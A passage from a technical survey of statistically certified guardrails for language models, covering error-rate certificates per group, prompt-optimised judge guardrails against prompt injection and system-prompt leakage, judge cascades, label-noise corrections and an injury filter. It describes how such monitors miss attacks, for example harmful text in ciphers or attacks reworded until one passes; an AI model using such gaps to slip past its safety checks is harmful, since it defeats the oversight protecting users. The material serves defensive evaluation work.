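|---|---|---|
| 1 | 179 | 179 |
| 5 | 287 | 1,435 |
| 50 | 450 | 22,500 |
| 500 | 600 | 300,000 |

The number of cases needed per group grows only with the logarithm of J, but each group needs its own cases, so the total grows quickly. Even with that many cases, 80% availability leaves an average of 10 out of 50 groups without a certificate.

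The required sample size depends much more on the gap between the true error rate and the limit than on the number of groups. With 50 groups and a 10% limit, the requirement is 450 cases per group if the true error rate is 5%, and 13,407 if it is 9%. The sample needed to tell two rates apart grows roughly with the inverse square of the gap between them, so shrinking the gap from five points to one multiplies the requirement by about 25. The rest of the thirtyfold increase comes from the greater variability of error counts at 9%.

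### Availability at one in 10,000

The same formula applies to a miss rate if each case is a harmful example. If the limit is 0.01% and the true miss rate is half that, one group needs about 194,000 harmful examples for 80% availability, and the detector may miss at most 12 of them. The smallest sample that can certify this limit is 29,956 examples with no misses, but the same detector would pass that test only 22% of the time.

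A better detector needs far fewer examples. If its true miss rate is a tenth of the limit, about 47,000 are enough, with one miss allowed. Splitting the harmful class increases the number needed. With 50 kinds of harm and a true miss rate at half the limit, each kind needs nearly half a million examples.

These figures treat n as known, but the number of usable cases varies from one random sample to another. Priye and colleagues give an example in which a certificate needs 29 error-free decided cases and the classifier decides half of all cases. A sample of 58 contains 29 decided cases on average, but it contains at least that many only 55% of the time. Similarly, a developer who labels enough random outputs to expect 299 harmful ones will find fewer than that about half the time.

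### Tool calls and comment moderation

Priye and colleagues measured how much traffic a certified guardrail could decide on four tasks. They combined several confidence signals into one score that predicts whether a decision is correct. They then set a threshold on this score within each group, using fixed-sequence testing (*Learn then Test*, 2021) at level δ/J. The guardrail abstains on every case in a group where no threshold passes. The table shows coverage with one certificate for all traffic, then with a separate certificate for every group, averaged over ten random splits with δ = 0.10.

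| Task | Correct without abstention | Groups | 30% error limit | 20% error limit | 10% error limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls | 83% | 4 | 100% / 84% | 79% / 41% | 17% / 9% |
| Blocking toxic comments | 89% | 5 | 100% / 100% | 100% / 91% | 97% / 85% |
| Classifying skin lesions | 86% | 7 | 100% / 81% | 100% / 72% | 52% / 46% |
| Recommending films | 76% | 18 | 100% / 86% | 65% / 47% | 32% / 4% |

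Qwen2.5-14B, an older open-weight language model, made the tool calls, and an automatic checker judged whether each was correct. The model was wrong on 17% of calls. By Kotte's formula for the minimum abstention, a guardrail must abstain on at least 7.8% of calls to reach a 10% error rate. The certified guardrail abstained on 83%. Imperfect ranking explains part of the difference. The small dataset explains another part, because only 753 calls were available for planning, certification and testing.

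At the 20% limit, dividing the film recommendations into two groups raised coverage from 65% to 79%, because each group could have a threshold that suited it. Separating all 18 genres left too few cases in each, which outweighed this benefit.

The moderation results look best, but they don't measure missed harm. The test included only comments that the classifier had already predicted to be toxic, so it left out any toxic comments that the classifier passed. An error meant blocking a comment that was not toxic.

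The comments also came from a pool in which 48% were toxic, because it contained every toxic comment in the source but only a sample of the others. If 90% of the classifier's blocks in this pool were correct, only about 0.1% would be correct in a pool where 1 comment in 10,000 was toxic, assuming it blocked the same shares of toxic and harmless comments.

### Merging small groups

An operator can make certificates easier to obtain by merging groups. Priye and colleagues wrote a program that searches for the merges with the highest expected certified coverage. In simulations where the program was given the true error rates, its merges gave an average of 15.7 percentage points more coverage than merging groups into units with similar numbers of cases. When it estimated the rates from data, the average gain fell to 0.5 points, partly because the search tends to pick merges whose estimated error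 rates are too low by chance.

Building eight candidate merges on half of the planning data and choosing among them on the other half recovered 6.0 points on average, but the median gain was only about 0.1 points. The average advantage over random merges was 2.1 points, so a developer could get much of the benefit by merging groups at random.

Merging also weakens the guarantee. If a harm detector's developer merges a rare kind of harm with a common one, the rare kind can again have a high miss rate even though the merged group's average is certified. The search would tend to merge them because it weights each group by its share of traffic, and a rare kind contributes almost nothing. In a dataset of requests to a digital assistant, with categories belonging to 18 scenarios, forbidding merges across scenarios lowered coverage by 17 to 25 points, and on average fewer than six scenarios received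 any certificate.

In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026) keep the small groups and arrange them in a hierarchy. The model first checks a case against the threshold for its most specific group. If that group has no certificate, or the model is not confident enough, the case goes to the next broader group, and the model abstains if no group accepts it. The cases left for the broader groups tend to be harder, so Salem and colleagues calibrate each broader threshold on those leftover cases.

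For two small language models answering school science questions, this method decided a share of the questions 22 to 37 percentage points lower than a single overall threshold did. On a harder exam, one of the two models abstained on every question.

Both approaches require the operator to know a case's group when deciding it. This is easy when the group is a tool or a predicted category. But a miss rate for one kind of harm covers all outputs that truly are of that kind, including those the detector fails to identify. If a kind of harm has no certificate, the operator therefore cannot refer all outputs of that kind to reviewers, and has to either lower the pass threshold for all outputs or refer outputs by a visible feature, such as their language.

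### Dividing the error budget unequally

Equal shares of δ are convenient but not necessary. If each group j is tested with failure probability γ_j and these probabilities add up to at most δ, the chance of any false certificate is still at most δ.

Suppose two groups split δ = 0.05 and each has a 10% error limit. The classifier decides 1,000 cases in the first group, with a true error rate of 2%, but only 30 in the second, where it makes no errors. If the true error rate in the second group were 10%, the probability of no errors in 30 cases would be 0.9^30, or 4.2%. An equal split gives the second group 0.025, which is too small to certify it with fewer than 36 error-free cases. If it gets 0.045 instead, 30 are enough. The first group keeps 0.005 and is still almost certain to pass, because it can have about 75 errors and the expected number is only 20.

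Geneticists use the same idea when they test many genes at once. *Improving power in genome-wide association studies* shows that the best weights are largest for signals of medium strength, because strong signals pass without help and very weak ones are likely to fail whatever their share. The developer must fix the shares before looking at the certification data, but can use earlier data to choose them. *Optimal weighted tests for replication studies and the two-trials rule* (2025) does this with pairs of experiments, using the first to set the weights for the second.

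In simulations by Priye and colleagues, the best possible division raised coverage by 3.8 percentage points on average when the true error rates were known. A division based on estimated rates raised it by 1.1 points and helped in 68% of cases. Accounting for the uncertainty in the estimates increased the gain to 1.4 points. The gains were largest with many groups, a strict limit and few labels, as when a developer wants a certificate for each kind of harm. They are still small compared with the thousands of extra examples that a lower error limit requires.

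### Certificates after a distribution shift

Availability can also fall after deployment. Priye and colleagues tested this with CLINC, a dataset of requests that a classifier sorts by intent. They raised the share of requests that fit none of the categories from about 6% in the original evaluation data to 30%. With the old thresholds, the error rate on decided cases rose to 24.7%, above the limit of 10%.

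Resampling the certification data to match the new mix lowered the error rate to 6.5%, at 45.5% coverage. This required knowing the new mix exactly. Estimating it with a second classifier instead gave higher coverage, 68.7%, but an error rate of 13.3%, above the limit.

They then turned some confident correct answers into errors without changing the requests. Resampling cannot correct this kind of shift, because the requests look the same as before. When 5% of these answers became errors, recalibrating on fresh labels brought the error rate down to 8.7% at 51.7% coverage. When 10% did, recalibration produced no certificate in any repetition, and the classifier abstained on every request.

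The availability formula explains why the classifier abstained on every input. When a tenth of even the most confident answers are wrong, the true error rate is about equal to the limit at every threshold. The test then passes with probability at most γ, however many labels the developer collects. Abstaining was therefore correct, but it meant the classifier made no automatic decisions.

An operator has to notice the shift before recalibrating. Priye and colleagues simulated a monitor that labelled 5% of traffic. Across 2,000 labelled cases, it detected a 2.5% shift of this second kind only 11.3% of the time.

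### Guardrails that return only "block" or "allow"

All of these methods adjust a threshold on a score. Many guardrails are general language models that follow written instructions, known as the system prompt, and answer with one word. Several commercial providers do not reveal the probabilities behind that word. Without a score, the developer cannot move a threshold or send a middle band of cases to review, and can only change the system prompt.

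Jawad, Landeau and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Certified Prompt Optimization for LLM-as-a-Judge Guardrails*, treat the choice of prompt as a search with a limit on the share of attacks missed. Among prompts that meet the limit, they want the one with the highest benign pass rate, the share of harmless cases it allows. Their simpler method, certified prompt search (CPS), has four steps:

1. Draw 20 random samples from the training data and run an automatic prompt optimiser on each, which gives 20 prompts.
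2. Run every prompt on a separate set of labelled attacks, and calculate the exact binomial upper limit on its miss rate with δ/20 in place of δ.
3. Keep the prompts whose upper limit is at or below α.
4. Of these, choose the one that allows the most harmless cases in the certification set. If no prompt is left, issue no certificate.

The correction for 20 prompts is valid because the optimiser never uses the certification set. Jawad and colleagues used δ = 0.10, so they tested each prompt at 0.005. The last column of the table shows the lowest miss-rate limit that CPS could have certified if a prompt had caught every attack.

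| Dataset | What the guardrail should block | Attacks for certification | Lowest possible limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIPIA | Instructions hidden in documents | 903 | 0.59% |
| Deepset | Attacks written directly by users | 149 | 3.5% |
| System-prompt leakage | Replies that reveal confidential instructions | 140 | 3.7% |
| Sensitive information | Replies that disclose private data | 889 | 0.59% |

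### Reusing the certification attacks

CPS cannot succeed if none of its 20 prompts is good enough. Studying which attacks got through can help in writing a better prompt, but certification attacks used this way are no longer a valid test, because a prompt rewritten to catch them would score well on them without being better at catching new ones.

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues showed in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) that a developer can test repeatedly on the same held-out data if each test reveals very little. If all the earlier answers fit into k bits, they can lead to at most 2^k different next tests. Correcting for all of these possible tests keeps the guarantee valid, even though the developer chose the test after seeing earlier results.

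Twenty pass-or-fail checks have about a million possible histories, so splitting the allowed error probability δ equally among them would leave each with about a millionth of δ. But only 20 of those histories contain exactly one failed check. *Guaranteed Validity for Empirical Approaches to Adaptive Data Analysis* (Rogers, Srebro and colleagues, 2019) presents *Guess-and-Check*, a method that uses this by reserving more of δ for histories with few failed checks.

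Jawad and colleagues build this method into CRISP, their adaptive prompt search. In each of 20 rounds, a language model rewrites up to two prompts. It edits the best certified prompt to allow more harmless cases, and the uncertified prompt with the lowest training miss rate to block more attacks. The examples it sees come only from the training set. Each new prompt then goes through three stages:

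1. Calculate an upper limit on the miss rate from the training attacks. If this guess is above α, reject the prompt without using the certification attacks.
2. Otherwise, calculate the limit from the certification attacks. If it is lower than the guess, release the guess as the certified limit. The search learns only that the check passed.
3. If the check fails, release a rounded version of the miss rate on the certification attacks, plus a safety margin. The prompt is certified only if this total is at or below α.

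A failed check leaves less of δ for later checks than a passed one, because releasing a rounded miss rate reveals more than reporting a pass. With δ = 0.10, the first check has a failure probability of 0.037. If it passes, the second check is allowed 0.0092. If it fails and the method releases a miss rate rounded to a multiple of 5%, the second check is allowed only 0.00011, because the method must correct for 21 possible values. If a failed check leaves too little of δ for a valid answer, the search stops.

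Rogers and colleagues found in simulations that their method needed at least about 2,000 examples to answer more queries than using fresh data for each one. CRISP has fewer attacks than that, but it also tests far fewer prompts, at most 41. Dividing BIPIA's 903 attacks among 41 prompts would leave 22 for each. Even with no misses, 22 attacks cannot certify a miss rate below 24% after correcting for 41 tests, so reusing the attacks makes sense here.

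### What the two searches certified

Jawad and colleagues tested limits of 10%, 20% and 30% on the two prompt-injection datasets, BIPIA and Deepset, with two models as guardrails. Each entry gives the miss rate on fresh test attacks, then the benign pass rate.

| Model and dataset | Limit | CPS | CRISP |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-mini, BIPIA | 10% | 6% / 84% | 2% / 58% |
| | 20% | 12% / 86% | 11% / 86% |
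| | 30% | 25% / 88% | 20% / 86% |
| gpt-4o-mini, Deepset | 10% | No certificate | 2% / 83% |
| | 20% | 5% / 97% | 13% / 95% |
| | 30% | 16% / 96% | 11% / 96% |
| gpt-5.4-mini, BIPIA | 10% | No certificate | 1% / 78% |
| | 20% | No certificate | 14% / 85% |
| | 30% | 17% / 86% | 18% / 89% |
| gpt-5.4-mini, Deepset | 10% | No certificate | 4% / 94% |
| | 20% | 9% / 99% | 5% / 99% |
| | 30% | 15% / 100% | 9% / 100% |

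CRISP issued a certificate in all 12 settings and CPS in 8. But CRISP's adaptive search did not always find the better prompt. With gpt-4o-mini on BIPIA at the 10% limit, its prompt blocked 42% of harmless documents, while the CPS prompt blocked 16%. On the two tasks that screen replies, Jawad and colleagues tested only a 30% limit, which both methods met. CPS passed 78% of benign replies on system-prompt leakage and 97% on sensitive information, while CRISP passed 60% and 96%.

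One split of the data is weak evidence for a guarantee that may fail 10% of the time, so Jawad and colleagues repeated the BIPIA experiment with CRISP on 50 random splits. CRISP certified a prompt in 49 splits at the 20% limit and in all 50 at the 30% limit, and no certified prompt exceeded its limit on the test attacks. The splits reuse the same pool of attacks, so they are not independent trials. The average miss rates were 9% and 15%, about half the limits, which suggests that the method is cautious.

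These limits are 1,000 to 3,000 times as high as a miss rate of one in 10,000 (0.01%). Testing lower limits on the same data would not have certified that rate. With 903 attacks and no misses, CPS could have certified 0.59%, still 59 times as high. CRISP could not have gone below about 1.1% on BIPIA, because its certified limit starts from a guess based on only 301 training attacks. To certify 0.01%, CPS would need about 53,000 attacks and a prompt that caught all of them. The certificate also does not cover attackers who keep rewording an attack until one version passes.

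### What "no certificate" means

A guardrail can be safe and still fail to earn a certificate. For the 10% limit on Deepset, CPS accepts a prompt only if it misses at most 5 of the 149 attacks. A prompt with a true miss rate of 5% is well within the limit but would pass this test only 24% of the time. It would probably earn a certificate if it were tested on more attacks.

More examples would have helped much less with gpt-5.4-mini on BIPIA. To pass at the 20% limit, a prompt could miss at most about 16.5% of the 903 attacks, and all 20 prompts missed more. The developer needed better prompts, which CRISP found. A developer can tell these cases apart by comparing the observed miss rate with the limit. The sample is probably too small if the miss rate is well below the limit, and the guardrail needs improvement if the miss rate is close to or above it.

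In either case, the operator has no guarantee until that work is done. If the detector gives a score, the operator can send more cases to review and try to certify the rest. If a guardrail returns only "block" or "allow", the operator can't separate out the doubtful cases, and to get a certificate must either send all traffic to reviewers or another system, or accept a higher error limit.

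## Language-model judges that pass doubtful cases to a stronger judge

An operator can send a doubtful case to a second model before involving a person. The second model is usually more accurate and more expensive, so it should receive only the cases the first cannot settle. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, built a cascade of this kind and proved an upper limit on how often its decisions differ from human decisions.

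The judges compare two answers to the same request and pick the one people would prefer. The user sets a target agreement rate, 1 − α, and receives a certificate that the cascade agrees with the human label on at least that share of the cases it decides. The cascade abstains when no judge is confident enough to decide.

### Confidence from simulated annotators

Language models tend to overestimate how often people will agree with them. On AlpacaEval, a set of instructions with pairs of responses, GPT-4-turbo agreed with the human majority 72.4% of the time. The probability it gave its answer differed from its accuracy by 21.7 percentage points on average. Asking it to state its confidence as a number worked no better.

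Jung and colleagues instead prompt the judge N times. Each prompt includes K example choices by one human annotator, and the judge predicts what that annotator would choose next. They average the N probabilities for each answer, choose the answer with the higher average, and use that average as the confidence. If the simulated annotators disagree, the average moves towards one half. With N and K both set to five, the gap between confidence and accuracy fell to 9.5 points.

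When the example choices were random instead of reflecting the annotators' preferences, the gap still fell to 11.3 points. Prompting several times with different examples therefore accounts for about 85% of the improvement on AlpacaEval and about three-quarters on TL;DR, a set of summaries.

### Calibrating one judge after another

The cascade needs a separate threshold for each judge. With three judges, the calibration works as follows:

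1. Run the cheapest judge on every calibration case. Find its threshold by fixed-sequence testing with the exact binomial bound, using δ/3 in place of δ.
2. Remove the cases that this judge decides, and calibrate the second judge in the same way on the rest.
3. Do the same for the strongest judge, using only the cases that the first two left undecided.

The cascade's error rate on decided cases is a weighted average of the three judges' error rates, so it cannot exceed α unless at least one of theirs does. Each judge's error rate exceeds α with probability at most δ/3, so the probability that any of the three does is at most δ. The proof does not require the judges' errors to be independent.

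This averaging argument does not apply to a miss rate, because misses at successive stages add up. Suppose each of three judges labels 1% of the harmful outputs it receives as safe and refers 40% of them. The cascade labels 1% + 0.4% + 0.16%, or 1.56%, of all harmful outputs as safe. A harm detector's developer would have to either set a stricter limit for each judge or fix all the thresholds and test the whole cascade on fresh harmful examples.

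### Agreement, coverage and cost

The main experiments used Mistral-7B, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4-turbo, in that order, with δ = 0.1. These models are now outdated, but the method works with any judges. Chatbot Arena contains real conversations with chatbots. Auto-J is a benchmark for judges, and it also allows ties. The table shows averages over 1,000 random splits into calibration and test cases.

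| Dataset | Target agreement | Coverage | Share of decisions by GPT-4 | Splits that met the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR | 90% | 55.7% | 43.5% | 90.8% |
| Chatbot Arena | 85% | 63.2% | 17.5% | 91.0% |
| Auto-J | 80% | 42.6% | 28.9% | 90.2% |

Choosing GPT-4's threshold by its observed error rate, without a bound, met the target in only 48% to 57% of splits.

The best-known result is for a target of 80% agreement with people on a subset of Chatbot Arena. GPT-4 agreed with people only about 78% of the time when it judged every pair in that subset. The cascade exceeded 80% agreement at 79.1% coverage, and the two cheaper models made 88.1% of its decisions.

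Simulating five annotators removes the cascade's saving because each judge runs five times. At the 85% target, the cascade then cost 2.8 times as much as having GPT-4 judge every pair once. With one prompt per judge, it cost 65.5% as much as that GPT-4 baseline, and coverage fell only from 63.2% to 60.9%. At the 80% target, the one-prompt cascade cost 21.5% as much as the baseline, with 77.6% coverage.

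The reported agreement is closer to the targets than the exact bound should allow. At 77.6% coverage, the one-prompt cascade would accept about 388 of its 500 calibration cases. Even if a single judge decided them all, certifying 80% agreement would require about 84% observed agreement on those cases. Agreement on the test cases averaged only 80.2%, and a threshold with that true agreement rate would pass the calibration test about 3% of the time. The experiments may have used a looser rule than the one in the proof.

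Jung and colleagues also calibrated the cascade on conversations with some chatbots and tested it on conversations with others. It still met each target in more than 90% of splits, although coverage at the 85% target was only 55.4%. The distribution shift was mild, since the conversations came from the same website.

### Retests with other judges

In *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement*, Jin, Tao and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with three open-weight judges, Llama3-8B, Qwen2.5-72B and GPT-OSS-120B. They added HH-RLHF, a set of response pairs that people compared for helpfulness and harmlessness. They also trained a small neural network on about 3,000 extra examples per dataset to give higher confidence to cases where the judge agrees with people. Each entry gives coverage, then the share of 1,000 splits that met an 85% target.

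| Dataset | Simulated annotators | Trained confidence score |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval | 34.1% / 90.8% | 38.4% / 94.8% |
| Chatbot Arena | 51.8% / 90.2% | 56.4% / 92.7% |
| TL;DR | 45.8% / 73.6% | 47.6% / 79.2% |
| HH-RLHF | 31.0% / 46.9% | 36.9% / 51.6% |

Confidence scores that do not rise steadily with agreement, which Jin and colleagues blame for the failures, cannot fully explain them. Fixed-sequence testing is valid for any confidence score, so a poor one should only lower coverage. With the judges' own probabilities as confidence scores on HH-RLHF, the cascade decided 58.6% of cases and missed the target in every split. A valid procedure with δ = 0.1 could not fail that often on random splits of one dataset. A scan that continued past failed thresholds would depend on the score as Jin and colleagues describe.

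*Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to choices among 5 to 20 answers. The judge first uses conformal prediction to make a shortlist that contains people's favourite answer 90% of the time. It then picks one answer from the shortlist if that answer's lead is large enough. With error limits of 10% at each stage, the target is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%. This product holds only if the shortlist is at least as reliable on decided cases as on all cases. Li and colleagues checked this condition by experiment but did not prove it.

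They report that, with ten answers to choose from, two-stage cascades met the target in 91% to 94% of splits and single-stage ones in 64% to 68%. Some of their success rates are impossible given their other figures. On HH-RLHF, one single-stage judge averaged 86% agreement with a standard deviation of 1.3 points. With that mean and standard deviation, at most about 8% of splits could fall below 81%, whatever the shape of the distribution, but the reported failure rate is 20.7%.

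### Errors that two judges share

A stronger judge cannot correct the first judge's confident errors, because those cases are never passed to it. In an experiment in *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026), three inexpensive language models repeated nearly all of the most confident errors made by JEV, a hosted model that returns only a decision and its probability. Passing those cases to these models would therefore have corrected few of the errors.

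*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that cascades starting with such a model mainly save money. On seven test sets, a cascade matched the best language-model judge at 5.6% to 46.8% of its cost. The largest accuracy gain over the best single judge in the same group was 3.7 percentage points, and on that test set a judge outside the group did better than the cascade.

### What agreement with a human label certifies

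All of these guarantees concern agreement with labels. If the labels are wrong on a share e of the decided cases, a certified disagreement rate of α guarantees only that the true error rate is at most α + e. Label errors of 1% therefore raise a 15% limit only to 16%, but they raise a 0.1% limit to 1.1%, which is eleven times the certified rate.

For preferences, the only correct answer may be the majority opinion, which can itself be hard to establish. Jung and colleagues asked three to five people about each of 600 Chatbot Arena pairs. On average, 90.2% of the people asked chose the majority answer when the cascade had decided the pair, and 81.5% did when it had abstained. The original dataset has only one person's label per pair, so some of the cascade's apparent errors are probably cases where that person was in the minority.

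Whether an output is harmful is often a more factual question, since instructions for making a poison either work or do not. A labeller can therefore be wrong, and whether these errors raise or lower the measured rate depends on which kind is more common.

### The Rogan–Gladen correction

Let π be the true prevalence of harm, s the labeller's sensitivity (the share of harmful outputs labelled harmful) and f the labeller's false alarm rate. The apparent prevalence p, the share of all outputs labelled harmful, is

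p = sπ + f(1 − π)

Solving for π gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, published in 1978 and derived for language-model judges in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026):

π = (p − f)/(s − f)

Suppose 1 output in 10,000 is harmful and a labeller has 90% sensitivity and a 0.1% false alarm rate. In a million outputs, the labeller correctly marks 90 as harmful and wrongly marks about 1,000. The apparent prevalence is 0.00109, about eleven times the true figure, and only about 8% of the "harmful" labels are correct.

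The formula gives the correct prevalence if s and f are known exactly. According to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026), it becomes unstable when s − f is small. Here s − f is large enough, at 0.899, but p − f is only 0.00009, so a slight error in f makes the estimate badly wrong. If the developer estimates f as 0.09%, the corrected prevalence is about twice the true value. If the estimate is 0.11%, the corrected prevalence is negative. Even if the developer measured f on 100,000 outputs known to be harmless, its standard error would be 0.01%, as large as the prevalence itself. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives a confidence interval that allows for uncertainty in both s and f, but at this prevalence the interval would usually be too wide to be useful.

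The same problem also occurs when the rates are much higher. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) estimated a false alarm rate of 3.2% for a judge that looked for pairs of similar review comments, so it set the corrected rate to zero whenever the apparent rate was below 3.2%. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) estimated the false alarm rate for one dataset from only three labels, and three of its four corrected rates for that dataset were negative.

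### Labels that hide misses

False "harmful" labels also inflate a detector's measured miss rate. A detector that misses 10% of harmful outputs and flags 1% of harmless ones will pass about 990 of the 1,000 outputs wrongly labelled harmful and 9 of the 90 correctly labelled harmful. Its measured miss rate is then about 92% instead of the true 10%.

Harmful outputs that the labeller overlooks can make the measured miss rate too low. Suppose the detector misses 10 of 100 harmful outputs and the labeller also overlooks 10. If their errors are independent, the detector will have caught about 81 of the 90 outputs the labeller marks as harmful and missed 9, so the measured miss rate is still 10%. But some outputs, such as instructions hidden in technical language, may be hard for both. If the labeller overlooks 8 of the 10 outputs that the detector missed, the measured miss rate falls to 2 in 90,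 or 2.2%. An exact binomial bound computed from these labels would apply to the miss rate among outputs the labeller marks as harmful, rather than among all harmful outputs.

The Rogan–Gladen correction cannot account for harm when the labels record none. *Catching One in Five* (2026) tested a language-model judge that found only about a fifth of the kinds of defect in an automated transaction service. In one batch, the judge reported none, although human reviewers confirmed 23. When the apparent rate is zero, the corrected rate is zero or negative, whatever the judge's sensitivity.

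### The Neyman–Pearson algorithm with noisy labels

The umbrella algorithm sets a threshold from held-out harmful examples, so wrong labels among them affect its limit on the miss rate. Yao, Rava and colleagues (2021) adjust the algorithm for label errors in *Asymmetric error control under imperfect supervision*. They assume that label errors within each class are unrelated to the content of the output, so a subtle harmful output is no more likely to be mislabeled than an obvious one.

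Let a be the share of outputs labelled harmful that truly are harmful, and b the share of outputs labelled harmless that are actually harmful. At a given threshold, let M be the true miss rate and P the share of truly harmless outputs that pass. The corresponding rates measured with the noisy labels are

M′ = aM + (1 − a)P

P′ = bM + (1 − b)P

Subtracting one equation from the other removes the unknown true rates:

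M′ − M = (P′ − M′) × (1 − a)/(a − b)

The right side contains only measured rates and the two noise levels. For a harm detector, the adjusted algorithm has four steps:

1. Divide the outputs labelled harmful into three parts, for training, for setting the threshold and for estimating the gap M′ − M. Divide those labelled harmless into two parts, for training and for estimating the gap.
2. Treat each score in the threshold-setting part as a possible threshold, and calculate the exact upper limit on M′ there.
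3. Subtract the estimated gap, or zero if the estimate is negative.
4. Choose the highest threshold for which the result is at most α.

Ignoring the label noise is safe under the paper's assumption, but it leads to more false alarms than necessary. A detector passes harmless outputs more often than harmful ones, so harmless outputs mixed into the harmful sample raise the apparent miss rate. Suppose the scores of the two classes follow bell curves two standard deviations apart, and 15% of the labels in each class are wrong. A threshold with an apparent miss rate of 5% then has a true miss rate of 0.6% and a false alarm rate of 70%. A threshold with a true miss rate of 5% has a false alarm rate of 36%.

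Overestimating the noise is dangerous because the correction then subtracts too much. Yao and colleagues simulated data in which 5% of the labels in each class were wrong, and set a 10% error limit and δ = 0.1. The table shows how often the true error rate exceeded the limit.

| Noise level assumed | 200 examples per class | 2,000 examples per class |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (original algorithm) | 0.3% | 0% |
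| 3% | 5.5% | 0.5% |
| 5% (correct) | 7.8% | 8.7% |
| 7% | 13.6% | 46.2% |

More data makes the overestimate worse because the algorithm settles more precisely on the wrong threshold. Even an unbiased estimate of the noise fails, since it is too high about half the time. The method needs a guaranteed lower bound on the true noise, which Yao and colleagues rely on experts to supply. Their guarantee is also slightly weaker than the original, because the failure probability can exceed δ by an amount that shrinks as the sample grows.

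When harm is rare, the adjustment is very sensitive to errors. In the running example, a is about 8%, so the factor (1 − a)/(a − b) multiplies any error in the measured difference P′ − M′ by about 11. A developer would do better to check the "harmful" labels first.

The assumption about content is also doubtful for harmful text. Suppose 1% of harmful outputs are in a cipher that labellers cannot read and that the detector always passes as harmless. None of these outputs appear in the harmful sample, so both the original and the adjusted algorithm could certify a miss rate of 0.5% when the true rate is at least 1%.

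### Repeated labelling and adjudication

A second reading removes false "harmful" labels with little extra work. In the running example, another labeller with the same error rates would read only the 1,090 outputs already marked harmful. If the two labellers err independently, keeping only the outputs that both marked harmful leaves about 81 harmful outputs and one harmless one.

Finding the 10 overlooked outputs is much harder because they are spread among nearly 999,000 outputs labelled harmless. Rereading all of those outputs would find about 9 of the 10, along with another 1,000 false alarms to check.

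Taking the majority of three independent labels on every output would bring the apparent prevalence almost exactly to 1 in 10,000. Part of that accuracy arises because about three false alarms per million outputs offset about three missed outputs. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, a judge made 8 false positives and 16 false negatives, yet its estimated rate was wrong by only 4 percentage points. An accurate prevalence is therefore weak evidence that individual labels are right, and a miss rate depends on those labels.

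Adding labellers helps only to the extent that their errors are independent. If 5% of harmful outputs look harmless to anyone without a chemistry degree, a majority vote of untrained labellers will miss them, however many labellers there are. An adjudicator can do better with expertise or evidence that the labellers lacked, such as the result of running the code in an output.

*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) collected human labels carefully, but on a small scale. Two people independently labelled 60 dialogues for lies without seeing any judge's verdict, and the researchers resolved disagreements by consensus. Half of the dialogues were labelled only after the judge's instructions were final. Even with perfect labels and no errors, however, 60 harmful examples could not certify an error rate below 4.9%. In contrast, *Do LLM Recommenders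 Know When They're Hallucinating?* showed labellers the judge's verdict, and acknowledges that this could bias their labels towards it.

If an expert reviews only the cases where two labellers disagree, the errors they share go uncorrected. To look for shared errors, the expert has to check a random sample of the outputs that both labelled harmless. Certifying that fewer than 1 in 100,000 of these outputs are harmful would take about 300,000 expert readings, even if the expert found no harm. Testing the labellers on known harmful outputs takes less work, but it covers only the kinds of harm that someone has collected examples of.

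## Filters on harmful text: an injury filter and a chatbot safeguard

A filter on a language model's output can discard doubtful text and have the model write something else, rather than pass the text to a stronger judge as a cascade does. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tried this in 2022 with a filter meant to keep injuries out of stories. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, later built filters meant to stop people from getting a chatbot's help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

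### Reject and regenerate

Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, gave a language model three sentences of fan fiction and had it write a fourth. The new sentence was a failure if it introduced an injury at least as bad as a bruise or a cut, or showed that an earlier injury was worse than it had seemed. Illness and death also counted. A small classifier scored each proposed sentence. If the score was too high, the system discarded the sentence and the model tried again, for up to 100 attempts. If the system discarded all 100 sentences, it produced nothing.

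The final classifier rejected any sentence that it gave more than a 0.18% chance of containing an injury. This strict threshold also led it to reject 24.5% of harmless sentences. Refusing a quarter of harmless requests would make a chatbot impractical, but this system only has to try again after a false alarm, because most stories can continue harmlessly in many ways.

Contractors compared filtered and unfiltered sentences for 5,000 prompts. They preferred the filtered one 49.4% of the time, plus or minus 0.67 percentage points, with ties counted as half and a failure to produce anything counted as a loss. Equal quality would give 50%, so the filter lowered the preference rate by at most about 1.3 points. Its main drawback was the extra computation. The classifier rejected 50% to 60% of the sentences proposed during generation, so each accepted sentence took 2 to 2.5 attempts on average.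 This rejection rate is higher than 24.5% because prompts that lead naturally to an injury take many attempts.

Ziegler and colleagues caution that the result may not carry over to other open-ended writing. It would not carry over to a factual question with one right answer, where every accurate reply might score above the threshold.

### Two misses among 2,447 injuries

To measure the miss rate on ordinary prompts, Ziegler and colleagues collected 100,033 new snippets, each with a random prompt and one unfiltered continuation. Two people labelled every snippet, and a third settled the 391 disagreements. The labellers found injuries in 2,447 snippets, or 2.4%.

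The table covers a baseline classifier and three later versions, each trained on one more set of examples written to fool it. The thresholds came from other data, so the exact binomial bound applies to the misses. The last column gives an estimate of how often the whole system's output still contains an injury.

| Classifier | Injuries missed | Upper 95% limit on the miss rate | False alarm rate | Outputs with an injury (95% interval) |
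|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 2 (0.08%) | 0.26% | 25.5% | 0.0030% (0–0.0070%) |
| With hand-written examples | 3 (0.12%) | 0.32% | 27.0% | 0.0049% (0–0.0100%) |
| With paraphrases added | 2 (0.08%) | 0.26% | 27.8% | 0.0034% (0–0.0080%) |
| With tool-assisted examples added | 2 (0.08%) | 0.26% | 24.5% | 0.0022% (0–0.0056%) |

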